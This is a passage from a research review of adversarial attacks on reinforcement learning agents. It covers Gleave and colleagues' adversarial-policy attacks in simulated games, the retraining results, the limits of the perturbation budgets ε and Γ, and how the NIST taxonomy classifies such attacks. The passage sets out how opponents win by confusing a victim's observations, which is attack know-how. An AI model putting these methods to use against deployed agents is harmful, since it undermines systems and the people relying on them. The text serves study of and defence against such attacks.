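In the attack by Gleave and colleagues, the attacker could watch the victim act but had no access to its network. Because the victim's policy stayed fixed, the attacker could treat it as part of the environment, as SA-RL does. They trained each adversarial opponent with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The opponent received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores.

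In the game You Shall Not Pass, the victim tries to run past a blocker and reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the victim usually fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues also tested a "masked" victim, which was always given the same typical starting position for the blocker instead of its real position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

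| Blocker | Normal victim | Masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | at most 1% |

Hiding the blocker from the victim made the victim worse against a normal opponent but almost unbeatable against the adversarial one. The adversary therefore won by affecting what the victim saw, not by physically blocking it. Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain these wins, because blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of games.

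The attack was weaker in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls over loses. The adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did poorly when four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoid robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the numbers they observe. It controlled 24 of them in the humanoid games and 15 in the ant games. But the ants also have different bodies, and a four-legged robot may be harder to topple.

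Retraining the victim against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that won at least as often as the old one. The new adversary tripped the victim by lying in its way, so retraining may have forced the attacker to rely on physical contact instead of confusion.

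The per-step budget ε measures the distance between a true observation and a false one. In these attacks the victim sees the opponent's real position, so that distance is zero and ε can't describe them. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the harm from perturbed observations would also be zero, although the victim loses most of its games. The bound is still correct, but it assumes that the environment stays the same, and here the attacker changes the environment by moving.

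The step budget Γ doesn't fit either, because an opponent is present at every step and the game has no unperturbed version to return to between attacks. Instead, the opponent's body, the rules of the game and the amount of practice against the victim limit the attacker. In sumo, for example, the rule against falling over prevented the strategy that worked in You Shall Not Pass.

Behzadan and Munir had studied a similar attack, in which one car learns to make another crash. Gleave and colleagues chose games with a winner and a loser because driving depends on cooperation, so even the best possible driver may be exploitable.

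Ilahi and colleagues classify Gleave and colleagues' work as a test-time, black-box attack on the state, in the subcategory of changes to the environment. This correctly describes how the attack reaches the victim, but puts it in the same main category as attacks that edit pixels. Ilahi and colleagues do note that an attacker may be unable to reach a car's sensors and may have to change the car's surroundings instead.

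### The NIST taxonomy and later use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy intended to give the field a common vocabulary. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, first separates predictive AI from generative AI, then classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

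According to NIST's web summary of its guidance, the taxonomy covers attacks on all viable learning methods, including reinforcement learning. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues define reinforcement learning as a method by which an agent learns to maximise its reward, but their index of attack types has no entry specific to it. The edition's section on the security of agents is in the part on generative AI, and in the introduction "agent" refers to language models that take actions such as browsing the web.

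Lin and colleagues' two attacks come closest to what NIST calls evasion. Vassilev and colleagues define evasion by a change in a sample's classification, so their definition leaves out an agent's return and the state it reaches. Their closest equivalent to a step budget is the distinction between "sparse" attacks on video, which perturb a few frames, and "dense" attacks, which perturb all of them. But these attacks try to change the label of a finished video, so an early mistake can't alter later frames.

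Policy induction is closest to data poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues say applies to every learning method. It also resembles "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker changes training examples but not their labels. Behzadan and Munir's attacker likewise changes frames but not rewards. The match is only partial, because perturbing a frame also changes the DQN's learning target, which serves as the label.

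The same result can also fall into two different NIST categories. Poisoning that makes a model worse on all inputs violates availability, while evasion violates integrity. An attack that makes an agent lose at Pong could therefore be either kind of violation, depending on whether it happened during or after training.

Recent papers on agents use the 2017 vocabulary inconsistently. For example, *Sharpening the Spear* keeps Γ, while *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* gives ε a different meaning. Haroon and colleagues' jamming attack has no perturbation to measure with ε, but it fits Behzadan and Munir's 2018 definition of an attack on availability because a jammed machine can't respond to changes.
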